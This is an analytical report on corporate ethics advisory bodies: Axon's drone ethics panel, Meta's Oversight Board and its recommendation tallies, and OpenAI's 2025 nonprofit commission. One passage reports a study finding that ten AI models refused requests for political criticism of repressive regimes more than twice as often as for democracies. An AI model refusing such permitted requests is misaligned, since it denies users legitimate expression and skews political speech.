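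The case for ION depended on drones replacing guns and not milder forms of force. Axon paid for a review of the research on whether ordinary Tasers had done so. Only three studies estimated the effect of Tasers on police use of force, and their results were mixed:

- In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no fall in the use of guns. Force incidents declined after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
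- In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts that included colleagues with Tasers, but the researchers had not assigned the Tasers at random.
- In Las Vegas, officers replaced more severe force with Tasers, but only in a training exercise where they faced no danger.

In May 2022 the panel voted eight to four against the trial, even assuming Axon would adopt every safeguard. The minority argued that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year, and that a carefully controlled trial in a few cities was justified if it might reduce that number. For some of them, the requirement of legislative approval was decisive.

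The majority accepted that the drones might save lives but did not trust the safeguards to work in practice. Written policies need enforcement, which many police forces lack, and officers rarely pay damages themselves when they break the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Vetting them would have a limited effect, because officers fired by one agency often find work at another. Some members also feared competitors would copy the product without the safeguards. Others thought expensive weapons would draw money away from alternatives to sending police, such as help for people in a mental health crisis.

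These are mostly objections to American policing, and Axon could not have met them by redesigning the drone. The advice was hard for the company to accept because it implied waiting for reforms outside its control. Friedman told The Record that Smith was disappointed by the vote, and that the panel never had a chance to explain its reasons to him.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the panel's vote, Axon announced that it had "formally begun development" of a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. The drone trade publication UAS Vision reproduced the announcement. Axon aimed to have a working prototype in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Schools would install the drones in advance and share their camera feeds, and a remote operator would disable the attacker within 60 seconds.

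The panel had advised against trialling a much more limited use, in which police officers at the scene would have used drones in place of guns. The new plan put drones inside schools, under remote operators and with permanent camera surveillance, which the panel had opposed for years. The members also doubted that the plan would work, because attackers often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and because a drone cannot open a classroom door, though Axon later suggested cutting holes in the doors.

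Axon told the panel shortly before going public, much as OpenAI later told its well-being advisers of a decision it had already made. "I begged Rick not to go public", Friedman recalled in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, adding that the operating principles required Axon to consult the panel first. Axon went ahead, but its announcement disclosed that most of the panel had voted against police use of such drones. It also invited the members to reconsider in light of the shootings. The panel replied publicly that the decision was "deeply regrettable".

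The former members called the announcement of the school plan a breach of Axon's written promise, and whether they were right depends partly on how one reads that promise. Axon's principles required it to consult the panel before launching a product, and a prototype was still a year away. But Axon had also promised to let the panel discuss the pros and cons when it was considering a risky new technology. It broke that commitment, because it had already decided on the school plan by the time the panel heard of it.

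The order of events over the next few days matters for judging what the resignations achieved. On Friday, Smith took questions on Reddit, where the EFF had urged people to challenge him. On Sunday, 5 June, Axon told Reuters that it was halting the project, according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The same day, board member Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer engineer, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. DroneDJ (2022) reports that this happened shortly before Axon announced the pause. The nine published their joint statement on Monday.

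The pause therefore came before the formal resignations, but Smith already knew they were coming, since he expressed regret in his statement that some members had "chosen to withdraw". Friedman and colleagues presented the pause as a response to the resignations, while Smith attributed it to "feedback", which by then included the panel's public criticism and the questions on Reddit. The EFF thanked both the panel and the people who had spoken up online. The resignations probably influenced Smith's decision, given the timing, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the wider protest.

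The nine objected that Axon had announced a far more intrusive plan without asking for their advice at all. Their statement stressed that they had always known the company could reject their advice, and that they had stayed when it did. They were not simply protesting at losing the argument about the drone trial. Only eight members had voted against the trial, and at least one of the nine, the Chicago community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for it. She told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful" and not completely thought through.

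### Smith's defence

Smith told the Associated Press that he had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police response in Uvalde, where officers waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. In remarks quoted by Security Magazine, he said he wanted to broaden the discussion beyond the panel. He denied trying to profit from the shootings and complained that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. In the statement announcing the pause, he conceded that passion had "led us to move quickly" and said the delivery date had never been a real launch timeline.

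This is partly persuasive, because twelve advisers cannot speak for every parent and teacher, and the panel itself had urged Axon in 2019 to engage more with the public. But Smith could have consulted the panel first, and could have held a public discussion without announcing that development had begun. "What's the emergency?" Friedman asked, noting that Axon did not expect to have anything ready for a couple of years. A few weeks' delay would have made very little difference. Smith's complaint about unanswered questions is also weak, because his announcement cut the discussion short.

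Axon later made a stronger case for the drones. In response to a shareholder proposal to abandon them, the company estimated that police could have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. Even if the figure is correct, it supports the police use that the panel had studied for a year, but has little bearing on drones in schools.

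### What the resignations achieved

Axon's drone project continued after June 2022. By that autumn Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to try to make armed drones more acceptable. At an Axon conference in January 2023, he announced partnerships with several drone makers, while the company called drones in schools an idea and not a product. That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground robots. Sky-Hero had already developed a device to distract suspects with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. An Axon spokesperson told The Markup in September 2023 that the Taser drone was still at an early stage and was not available to buy.

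Axon has since built a large business in drones that carry cameras. DRONELIFE (2025) described Sky-Hero's products as scouting tools for police tactical teams, with optional strobe lights. In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest another $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio, raising its stake to about 37%, according to CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026). Axon will be the only company selling Skydio drones to American and Canadian public safety agencies. The two firms had worked together since March 2021, according to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*, so Axon's drone business began before the dispute.

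Axon promotes these drones as a way to see an incident before officers arrive, and it did not mention arming them when it announced the Skydio deal. The full Taser system planned for 2024 was still an early concept a few months before that year began. Both the resignations and the technical problems the panel had pointed out may have contributed to the delay. The spokesperson also said interest in the idea was highest in public safety, which suggests schools were not eager to buy the system.

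Resigning brought the members some benefits. Friedman said that people in civil liberties and racial justice groups wrote to him approving of both the work and the decision to stop. If the nine had stayed, Axon could have kept pointing to an ethics panel while ignoring its agreement with the members. In January 2023 the members published their full reasoning on ION, but they did not need to resign to do this, because Axon had already agreed to a public report and its announcements had freed them to discuss the subject.

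The main drawback of resigning was that the members lost access they had valued for its "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were planning. The panel disbanded soon afterwards, and Axon's announcement of the pause did not commit it to consulting anyone before resuming. The members' accounts describe pleas and strong objections before 2 June, but no threat to resign. Smith could still have delayed the announcement at that point without a public retreat.

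Axon replaced the panel in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Regina Holloway, Axon's vice president for community relations, said the council would help bring justice and equity into product development, according to TMCnet (2022). She also spoke of using outreach "to educate communities on our products", which is closer to marketing than to oversight. Axon (2022) announced a British branch in October.

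This successor appears to have weaker standing. It reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led the panel and that its operating principles were not on the company's website. The old panel's reports were no longer there either. Axon would not say whether the new panel was advising on armed drones. The company has since published a report on the panel's work in 2023, and Axon's *Connected for Safety* (2026) still describes it as independent and as giving "ongoing input and feedback". These sources don't show whether the panel has ever opposed a product or, if it has, how Axon responded.

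Axon kept its promise on face recognition for more than three years after the old panel ended. In December 2025 the Edmonton Police Service in Canada announced a trial of body cameras with the technology, in partnership with Axon (*Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Smith called it "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. He now had to make his case through the press, whereas in 2019 he and his colleagues had been able to question the company's engineers before giving their opinion.

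## Meta's Oversight Board and its non-binding recommendations

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has promised to reply publicly to every recommendation from its Oversight Board within 60 days, a promise Axon never made to its panel. Unlike the panels at Google and Axon, the Board can also rule on individual posts, and Meta must follow those rulings unless doing so could break the law. In the same case, the Board can recommend changes to the rules that apply to such posts, which Meta may reject. Meta and the Board both publish figures on what happened to the recommendations.

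### Money, members and cases

The Oversight Board began work in 2020. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take back money it has paid in. The trust funds a company, Oversight Board LLC, which handles budget and operations. In the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the chair of the trust wrote that the Board's co-chairs had recently joined the LLC's managers, which gives Board members a say in spending. The trust protects members from a sudden funding cut during a dispute, but Meta decides whether to add more money.

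Facebook, now Meta, chose the first co-chairs and then worked with them to pick the other founding members. Under the charter, a committee of board members selects later candidates and the trustees appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes. These terms are close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend, and much stronger than those at DeepMind, which gained the final say over new health reviewers in 2018.

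Users can appeal to the Oversight Board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can refer cases too. In 2024 the Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals, only eight of them from Meta, and issued 65 decisions. That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals, so the binding rulings settle very few disputes. The cases matter more for the chance they give members to question Meta about the policy that applies to a post and recommend changes that would affect billions of users.

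Users supply nearly all the cases, so Meta's management has less control over the Oversight Board's agenda than Axon's management had over its panel's. The exception is the policy advisory opinion, which gives general advice on a policy without ruling on a post. The board can issue one only at Meta's request, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*.

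### From an altered video to a label

The Oversight Board's best-known recommendation on AI is that Meta label altered media that breaks no other rule, instead of removing it. The recommendation came from a February 2024 decision about a video of President Joe Biden, which had been edited without AI so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The Board called Meta's rule on manipulated media incoherent, but it upheld the company's decision to leave the video up because the rule covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say things they had never said.

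Meta agreed in April, at the end of the 60 days, and began labelling AI-created and altered content in May. The Oversight Board then obtained data from Meta on how people used the labels. Over 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked through to learn more on 6 million of the Facebook items, less than 2%, and 13 million of the Instagram items, about 4%. Meta clearly applied the labels on a large scale, but these figures don't measure whether the labels kept anyone from believing a fake.

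Meta would probably have introduced some labels even without the Oversight Board. The day after the Biden ruling, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced that Meta would label AI images made with other companies' tools, a plan it had almost certainly begun before the ruling. The Board more likely influenced Meta's decision to stop removing media merely because someone had altered it.

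In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have put a "High Risk AI" label on an AI-generated video that falsely showed heavy damage to buildings in Haifa during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Meta had left the video up without a warning. The Board called Meta's labelling "neither robust nor comprehensive enough", according to The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war*. It also found that Meta applied an industry standard for recording the origin of images and videos inconsistently, even to content from its own AI tools.

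Two more rulings followed in September. One concerned a deepfake that used a Scottish politician's face and voice to attribute invented remarks about refugees to the politician. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that Meta had not labelled the video because the uploader had not disclosed the use of AI. In the other case, someone had manipulated a Muslim activist's television interview about menstrual health education in order to ridicule her, and Meta had automatically closed both the complaint and the appeal. The Oversight Board called the company's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). It wanted Meta to use signs of AI manipulation to decide which complaints to review first, and to widen its rules on manipulated images. Meta had 60 days to reply, until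 mid-November.

Meta had thus done much of what the Oversight Board asked in 2024, but two years later the Board still considered the problem unsolved. A count of implemented recommendations doesn't show this, because it measures whether the company took the advice, not whether the advice worked.

### How often Meta follows the advice

The Oversight Board credits Meta with implementing a recommendation only if published information demonstrates it. Its annual report gave these totals as of 18 August 2025:

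| Status according to the Oversight Board | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented, with published proof | 60 |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 |
| Progress reported | 89 |
| Meta reports implementation, or says it already does the work, without published proof | 47 |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 |
| Declined | 34 |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 |

The rows add up to 315, although the report puts the total at 317. Its headline is that 74% of recommendations are implemented, in progress or work Meta says it already does. Those rows actually come to 77%. The discrepancy is small compared with the effect of choosing a different definition of success:

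| What counts as success | Share of all 315 | Leaving out the 89 in progress | Also leaving out the 47 without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full implementation with proof (60) | 19% | 27% | 34% |
| Full or partial implementation with proof (107) | 34% | 47% | 60% |
| The same, plus the 47 without proof (154) | 49% | 68% | n/a |
| The same, plus the 89 in progress (243) | 77% | n/a | n/a |

The 47% figure is probably the most useful for judging influence because it leaves out recommendations that are still open and gives Meta no credit for unproven claims. Some of the 47 recommendations without proof cover work that Meta says it was already doing, which cannot be evidence of influence. But others are ones that Meta says it carried out afterwards, and the published total doesn't separate the two groups.

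All 47 could reasonably be left out of the calculation, because advice that a company already follows doesn't show whether it is willing to change. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 60%. But it would also let Meta improve its score by claiming, without proof, that it was already doing what the board recommended.

The trend is moderately encouraging. Based on the changes listed in the report, the share of all recommendations with proof of at least partial implementation has risen from 29% to 34% since the previous annual report. But the number that Meta omitted or reframed has also risen, from 16 to 26. This is a weakness in a duty to reply, because a company can meet the deadline by answering a somewhat different recommendation from the one it received.

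Meta's own count is higher. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring feasibility can end in a refusal, as it did for 12 recommendations in the Oversight Board's table. Including recommendations still under assessment already made a large difference in Meta's first reply. *Facebook’s Response to the Oversight Board’s First Set of Recommendations* (Clegg, 2021) states that the company committed to action on 11 of 17 recommendations and was assessing five more, so the acceptance rate was 65% without those five and 94% with them.

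Meta's categories also include work it has not yet done. Meta (2021) defined "implementing fully" as covering work that it has done or will do, and "implementing in part" as agreeing with the overall aim and having done, or going on to do, related work. Press coverage can easily blur these distinctions. In April 2026, Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* cited the Oversight Board as saying that Meta had agreed to at least some changes in response to 75% of recommendations. A month later, Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reported that Meta had "ultimately implemented 75% of them".

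Meta sometimes marks recommendations as complete that it has implemented only in part. It did so with eight recommendations on transparency in the second half of 2025, according to the appendix to its report for that period. One concerned CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow the spread of posts, and its replacement, the Meta Content Library. The Oversight Board had asked for a survey in which at least 75% of a representative sample of users said they could reasonably carry on their research with the new library. Meta pointed to its talks with users and a public list of improvements, reported no survey result, and marked the recommendation complete.

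Another of the eight recommendations asked Meta to publish the number of accounts it restricts, by region and country. In response, Meta relied on reports it files under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which cover only EU states. European law requires these reports, so the Oversight Board can take little credit for them.

Both organisations have reasons to prefer a high number, since Meta wants to look responsive and the Oversight Board wants to look useful. The Board at least publishes a breakdown that readers can use to calculate a lower rate.

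### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace its US fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to posts. Meta would also loosen its hate speech rules and stop scanning for less severe violations unless users reported them. Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to "too much censorship", but Meta gave no data on error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

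Meta did not consult the Oversight Board on the changes, although Zuckerberg had once justified creating it by saying that Facebook should not make "so many important decisions" about speech on its own. Meta's duty to reply did not apply, because it begins only after the board makes a recommendation. The board also could not issue a policy advisory opinion on the changes unless Meta asked for one.

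The Oversight Board deliberately delayed four open cases on hate speech so that it could question Meta about the new rules. The end of fact-checking was harder to examine. Paolo Carozza, a law professor and board member, told Engadget that the subject did not come up through ordinary appeals.

In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta's hate speech policy changes as "hastily announced" and made 17 recommendations about them. But in two of the cases, it agreed with Meta that videos hostile to transgender people should stay up, because a majority saw too weak a link between removing them and preventing harm. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* reports that the board also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, study how the changes might harm LGBTQ people, and report publicly on its progress.

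The Oversight Board also asked Meta to compare Community Notes with fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume where false information could endanger the public. Eight months later, at the end of 2025, Meta was still "assessing feasibility", so it had not yet decided whether to make the comparison.

Meta did ask for advice on the next stage, requesting an opinion in November 2025 on extending Community Notes beyond the United States. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that the Oversight Board replied in March 2026 by recommending that Meta exclude repressive states, war zones and countries approaching major elections, or proceed there with great caution. The Board did not tell Meta to stop the expansion, but it doubted that the system could be Meta's main defence against misinformation, because notes appear late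 and in small numbers and don't reduce a post's reach. Meta had asked which factors should guide the expansion, which left the Board little room to reconsider the decision to replace fact-checkers.

In September 2026 Meta announced tests of Community Notes in parts of Latin America, and the Oversight Board's co-chairs responded with a public statement on the plans for 16 countries (Oversight Board, 2026). In October they issued another on Meta's handling of elections in Brazil and elsewhere. The co-chairs can issue such statements without an invitation from Meta or an appeal, but Meta has no duty to answer them.

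### Funding and AI in 2026

Meta has paid the Oversight Board more than $280 million in all. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut its support in 2026 and was referring fewer cases and policy questions. Engadget reported that Meta had paid only half of the money due for 2028.

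On 28 May the Oversight Board announced new money from Meta to keep it running through 2028. The sum was $13 million, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Accounts of Meta's previous commitment, in 2024, differ. CNA reports at least $30 million a year for three years, while the annual report describes a single contribution of $30 million. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Carozza wrote that Meta would continue to refer difficult cases, seek advisory opinions and answer recommendations. The trust gives the Oversight Board more warning than DeepMind's health reviewers had, but the board still depends on Meta's willingness to pay again.

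The Oversight Board's authority covers AI-generated posts on Meta's platforms, but not how Meta trains its AI models or when it releases them. Members have become interested in advising other AI companies, and one of them, Suzanne Nossel, argued that Anthropic's model Claude needed similar oversight. The board began talks with Meta about such work in the autumn of 2025, because Meta would have to agree to changes in its legal documents. By April 2026 Meta had not agreed. Its objection is understandable, since members have spent years learning confidential details of its systems and would be advising its competitors. But the need for Meta's consent also allows it to limit the work of a body it describes as independent.

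Research needs less cooperation from AI companies. In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a study of ten AI models, including some from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The models refused requests for political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as they refused such requests about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The Board called this "censorship by proxy" and urged the companies to be more transparent. At the time, no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

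### From posts to models

The Oversight Board's procedure for reviewing posts would be harder to apply to decisions about training and releasing models. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, so a ruling that takes months may still do some good. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Useful advice on a release would have to come beforehand, and the changes of January 2025 showed that the Board has no right to be consulted early even on Meta's content rules.

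A panel at an AI company would also have difficulty finding cases. Users usually notice when their posts disappear and can appeal, but nobody outside an AI company is notified when it shortens a safety test or changes its training data. A panel reviewing such decisions would depend on management or whistleblowers to learn of them. The Oversight Board's procedure would transfer better to decisions with an identifiable complainant, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer or a company's decision to close an account. The Board gained some relevant experience in the second half of 2025, when it took up its first review of how Meta disables accounts, according to Turner (2026) in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

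Checking whether an AI developer has complied would also take more access. Anyone can see whether Meta has changed its published content rules, but much of what a developer does to make a model safe leaves no public trace. The Oversight Board's implementation committee already uses some internal Meta data, according to the Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, and a panel on model releases would need far more.

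An AI developer that accepted a duty to reply to recommendations could adopt the Oversight Board's record-keeping almost unchanged, even for advice it was free to refuse. In many cases the Board specifies in advance what Meta must do for a recommendation to count as implemented, then keeps its own tally instead of accepting Meta's. This lets outsiders see that Meta closed the recommendation on researchers' access without reporting the survey result that was supposed to settle whether it had been implemented.

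## OpenAI's commission on its nonprofit, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI asked a small, temporary commission of outsiders to report within 90 days on how it should use its nonprofit arm. OpenAI did not promise to answer each recommendation, whereas Meta makes that promise to its Oversight Board. By the time the commission reported in July, OpenAI had already settled the most disputed question about its nonprofit.

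### The dispute over control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring that would have ended this control. It stood to lose $20 billion of a $40 billion investment if it did not restructure by the end of 2025, according to Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

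The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee nonprofits, had to approve the plan, according to an Associated Press report on Click2Houston (2025). The Markup reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was asking in January 2025 how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the nonprofit. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing to stop the conversion. In April a coalition of more than 50 organisations petitioned Bonta to halt it, according to Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025).

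### A narrow question

OpenAI announced the commission on 2 April 2025, a week before the petition. The board had told the company to convene experts who could explain "the most urgent and intractable problems nonprofits face". The commission would report to the board, a better arrangement than Axon's panel had, but the board promised only to "consider" its advice.

OpenAI appointed the advisers itself and named them on 15 April, a few days after the petition. The best known was Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union. Monica Lozano had published the Spanish-language newspaper La Opinión and sat on Apple's board. Robert Ross, a doctor, had run The California Endowment, a health foundation, and later joined OpenAI's council on well-being. Jack Oliver was a lawyer and Republican fundraiser. The convener, Daniel Zingale, had advised California governors of both parties and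 had been a senior executive at Ross's foundation.

The commission's members knew charities and Californian politics well, but Obsolete noted that they had no clear experience in AI governance. This mattered less for the question OpenAI had asked them, which was about philanthropy. OpenAI did not ask them whether the nonprofit should keep control of the company, what the nonprofit's assets were worth or whether its directors were independent enough, which were the questions OpenAI's critics were raising with the attorneys general. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had designed the commission partly to signal that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere".

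The commission interpreted its task broadly. Over three months it toured California, held seven listening sessions and invited written submissions. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) counted more than 500 people and 100 organisations as participants, and said the organisations represented over 7 million Americans. That last figure measures the organisations' reach, not participation. Participants included farmworkers' groups, food banks, churches and unions, as well as specialists such as the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. LatinoProsperity and TechEquity, whose leaders were prominent in the campaign against the conversion, also took part.

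Zingale told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that the commission had avoided all contact with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect its independence. OpenAI gave it "unfettered access" to senior researchers. Some people also used the commission to raise the question OpenAI had left out. *Tell the OpenAI Commission*, by the campaign group Ekō, supplied talking points for messages urging the commission to defend the nonprofit's mission against investors.

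### The decision that came first

On 5 May, 20 days after naming the advisers, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The nonprofit would appoint those directors and could remove them at any time, and any change in the mission would need its consent.

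OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta dated 15 May, attributes the decision to the board's deliberations, "consultation with civic leaders" and talks with both attorneys general. The civic leaders may have included the commission's advisers, but leaders of the coalition had also met OpenAI's executives that spring. Only the attorneys general could have held up the deal, so they are a much more likely cause of the decision than the commission, which had barely started its work.

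In the same letter, OpenAI's lawyers also cited the commission as a sign of the company's engagement with nonprofits, two months before the commission made any recommendations. According to Fortune, an OpenAI spokesperson also pointed to the newly launched commission when asked about a letter from former employees to the attorneys general.

### What the commission recommended

The report is dated 16 July 2025 and contains ten recommendations under three headings:

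- "Anchor the Mission" asks OpenAI to adopt a binding "People-First" charter, value the nonprofit's assets fairly and guarantee its funding. Directors should put the public mission first, and OpenAI should treat oversight by the attorneys general as a strength.
- "Invest in the People Sector as Infrastructure" covers money for local organising, health, education and public understanding of AI, along with an emergency fund for struggling civic groups. It also includes changes to philanthropy itself, such as term limits for grantmaking staff and a written commitment that a human will always lead the nonprofit.
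- "Operate as a Civic Platform" calls for rapid-response money, open competitions for new ideas and formal ways for communities to give feedback and dissent. OpenAI should document how public input changes its behaviour.

The commission also suggested funding independent safety research and testing an "AI dividend" in a tribal or rural area where automation had displaced workers. It discussed governance too, which it had not been asked about, but its advice there mostly supported what OpenAI had announced in May.

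Few of the recommendations are specific enough to check. The commission said the emergency fund should be "substantial" but gave no amount, and much of the report describes what the nonprofit "can" or "could" do. OpenAI therefore had far more room than Meta usually has to decide for itself whether it had complied.

The board of directors replied on 17 July, the day the report came out, in a three-paragraph statement that OpenAI published. The directors thanked the commission and called the contributions "valuable input", but neither accepted nor refused any of the recommendations. The table compares the main recommendations with what OpenAI and its nonprofit did afterwards.

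| Recommendation, July 2025 | Later action | Already announced, or required by others? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the nonprofit independent and accountable to the attorneys general | October 2025: the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new public benefit corporation | Yes. OpenAI had announced this in May and needed the attorneys general's approval |
| Value the nonprofit's assets fairly and secure its funding | October 2025: the Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company | Mostly. OpenAI had promised a large shareholding in May, and the coalition had pressed for a transparent valuation since January |
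| Set up an emergency fund for civic groups | July 2025: OpenAI announced a $50 million fund. December 2025: first grants | No sign of either |
| Spread public understanding of AI | September 2025: AI literacy became one of the fund's three areas | Partly. OpenAI was already working with a teachers' union on AI training |
| Use philanthropy to improve health | October 2025: OpenAI pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience | Partly. OpenAI had named health as a field of interest in April |
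| Close gaps in economic opportunity | May 2026: the Foundation committed $250 million to help workers and economies adapt to AI | No sign of either |
| Support arts and local media | June 2026: both became priorities in a second $50 million round | No sign of either |
| Adopt a binding charter, term limits for grantmaking staff and a human-leadership rule | July 2025: the directors' reply neither accepted nor refused these | No sign of either |

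### The fund for community organisations

The grant fund is the best evidence that the commission influenced OpenAI. OpenAI announced it the same month as the report, and has since given the commission more credit for it. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) traces the idea to the commission's listening sessions, as well as to a separate event for nonprofits and talks with other partners. Nine months later, OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) said simply that the Foundation had launched the fund "at the recommendation of our Nonprofit Commission". OpenAI may well have been planning some grants anyway, since it had promised philanthropy on a much larger scale before the commission met.

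The fund differed from the one the commission had described. The commission wanted quick funding to keep local groups running after other donors withdrew, and it wanted community partners to help design the fund. OpenAI instead invited proposals on AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. It gave priority to organisations with budgets above $500,000, which put the smallest grassroots groups at a disadvantage. But the grants were unrestricted, and applicants did not need to be using AI already.

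Nearly 3,000 organisations applied, and in December 2025 the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them. At least one recipient, the African American Community Service Agency, had taken part in the commission's consultation. Outside advisers reviewed the applications, but the board of directors made the final choices, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Communities therefore had some say in the fund's purpose, but much less in who received the money.

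The directors chose the recipients of the remaining $9.5 million without an open call. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) names six recipients, five of them in health. One is a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, although the fund's earlier open call had excluded centres inside larger institutions.

The second round was closer to some of the commission's ideas. Zingale had told the Associated Press that the commission recommended funding theatre, art and health because some of the money should go to "human to human activities". The 2026 round gave priority to arts organisations, local journalism and groups that help people obtain legal aid and benefits. It also admitted some community foundations that pass grants on to others. The commission had recommended using community foundations as intermediaries. On 1 October the Foundation announced $50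 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

### A much richer nonprofit

The two rounds were large compared with the nonprofit's earlier giving but tiny compared with what it now owns. It gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which values its OpenAI shares and rights to shares at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. A $50 million round is 0.03% of that.

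Bigger sums have gone to programmes with weaker links to the commission. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within the year, in areas including life sciences, jobs and community programmes. The $250 million for workers followed in May, partly to study new ways of sharing the economic gains from AI, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. This is close to the commission's call for a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, but many people were already worried about AI and jobs, and the Foundation would have had good reason to work on the subject without the commission.

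OpenAI has followed the commission's advice on independence less closely. The commission had called for "insulation from for-profit interference", but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Foundation shared all but one of its directors with the company. The overlap may help the Foundation supervise the company closely, but nearly the same people represent both when their interests conflict. The Chronicle added that the Foundation has no legal duty to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year, and that it had issued subpoenas to nonprofit critics in litigation over the restructuring. The subpoenas are hard to reconcile with the commission's request for ways to dissent.

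### A channel for outsiders, or cover for a plan

Supporters of the commission can argue that it heard from people who would otherwise have had no access to OpenAI. Zingale said that many of the people it met felt uninformed about AI and wanted to know "where are the important choices being made and who's making them". At a session in rural northern California, someone asked whether part of the money made from data mining could go to the people who supplied the data. The commission included such questions in a public report to the directors, and afterwards more than 200 community groups received money they could spend freely.

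The commission acknowledged that some communities were sceptical of its process because of past experience with "symbolic inclusion", and that many complained of consultations held after decisions had been made. Brandon Nicholson of the Hidden Genius Project, an Oakland group that trains young Black men in technology, told the commission: "If we say, we hope they listen, then we've already lost."

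Critics had objected before the commission began its work. Orson Aguilar, who leads LatinoProsperity and helped lead the coalition, told Obsolete that the commission was "a calculated PR stunt to distract us from the real issue", which he saw as the transfer of charitable assets to private owners. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, said the commission did nothing to settle whether the nonprofit would keep legal control. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, thought OpenAI's search for charitable uses of its technology was commendable but irrelevant to whether the nonprofit could abandon its mission.

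These objections became somewhat weaker in May 2025, when OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control, but they remain persuasive about the commission's role. The commission probably influenced how OpenAI designed a $50 million fund, whereas the attorneys general had power over the restructuring itself. OpenAI nonetheless cited the commission in its defence to one of them. The charge of ethics washing is too strong, because OpenAI acted on at least one major recommendation. However, the company gained credibility from the commission in a dispute that the commission had no authority to resolve.

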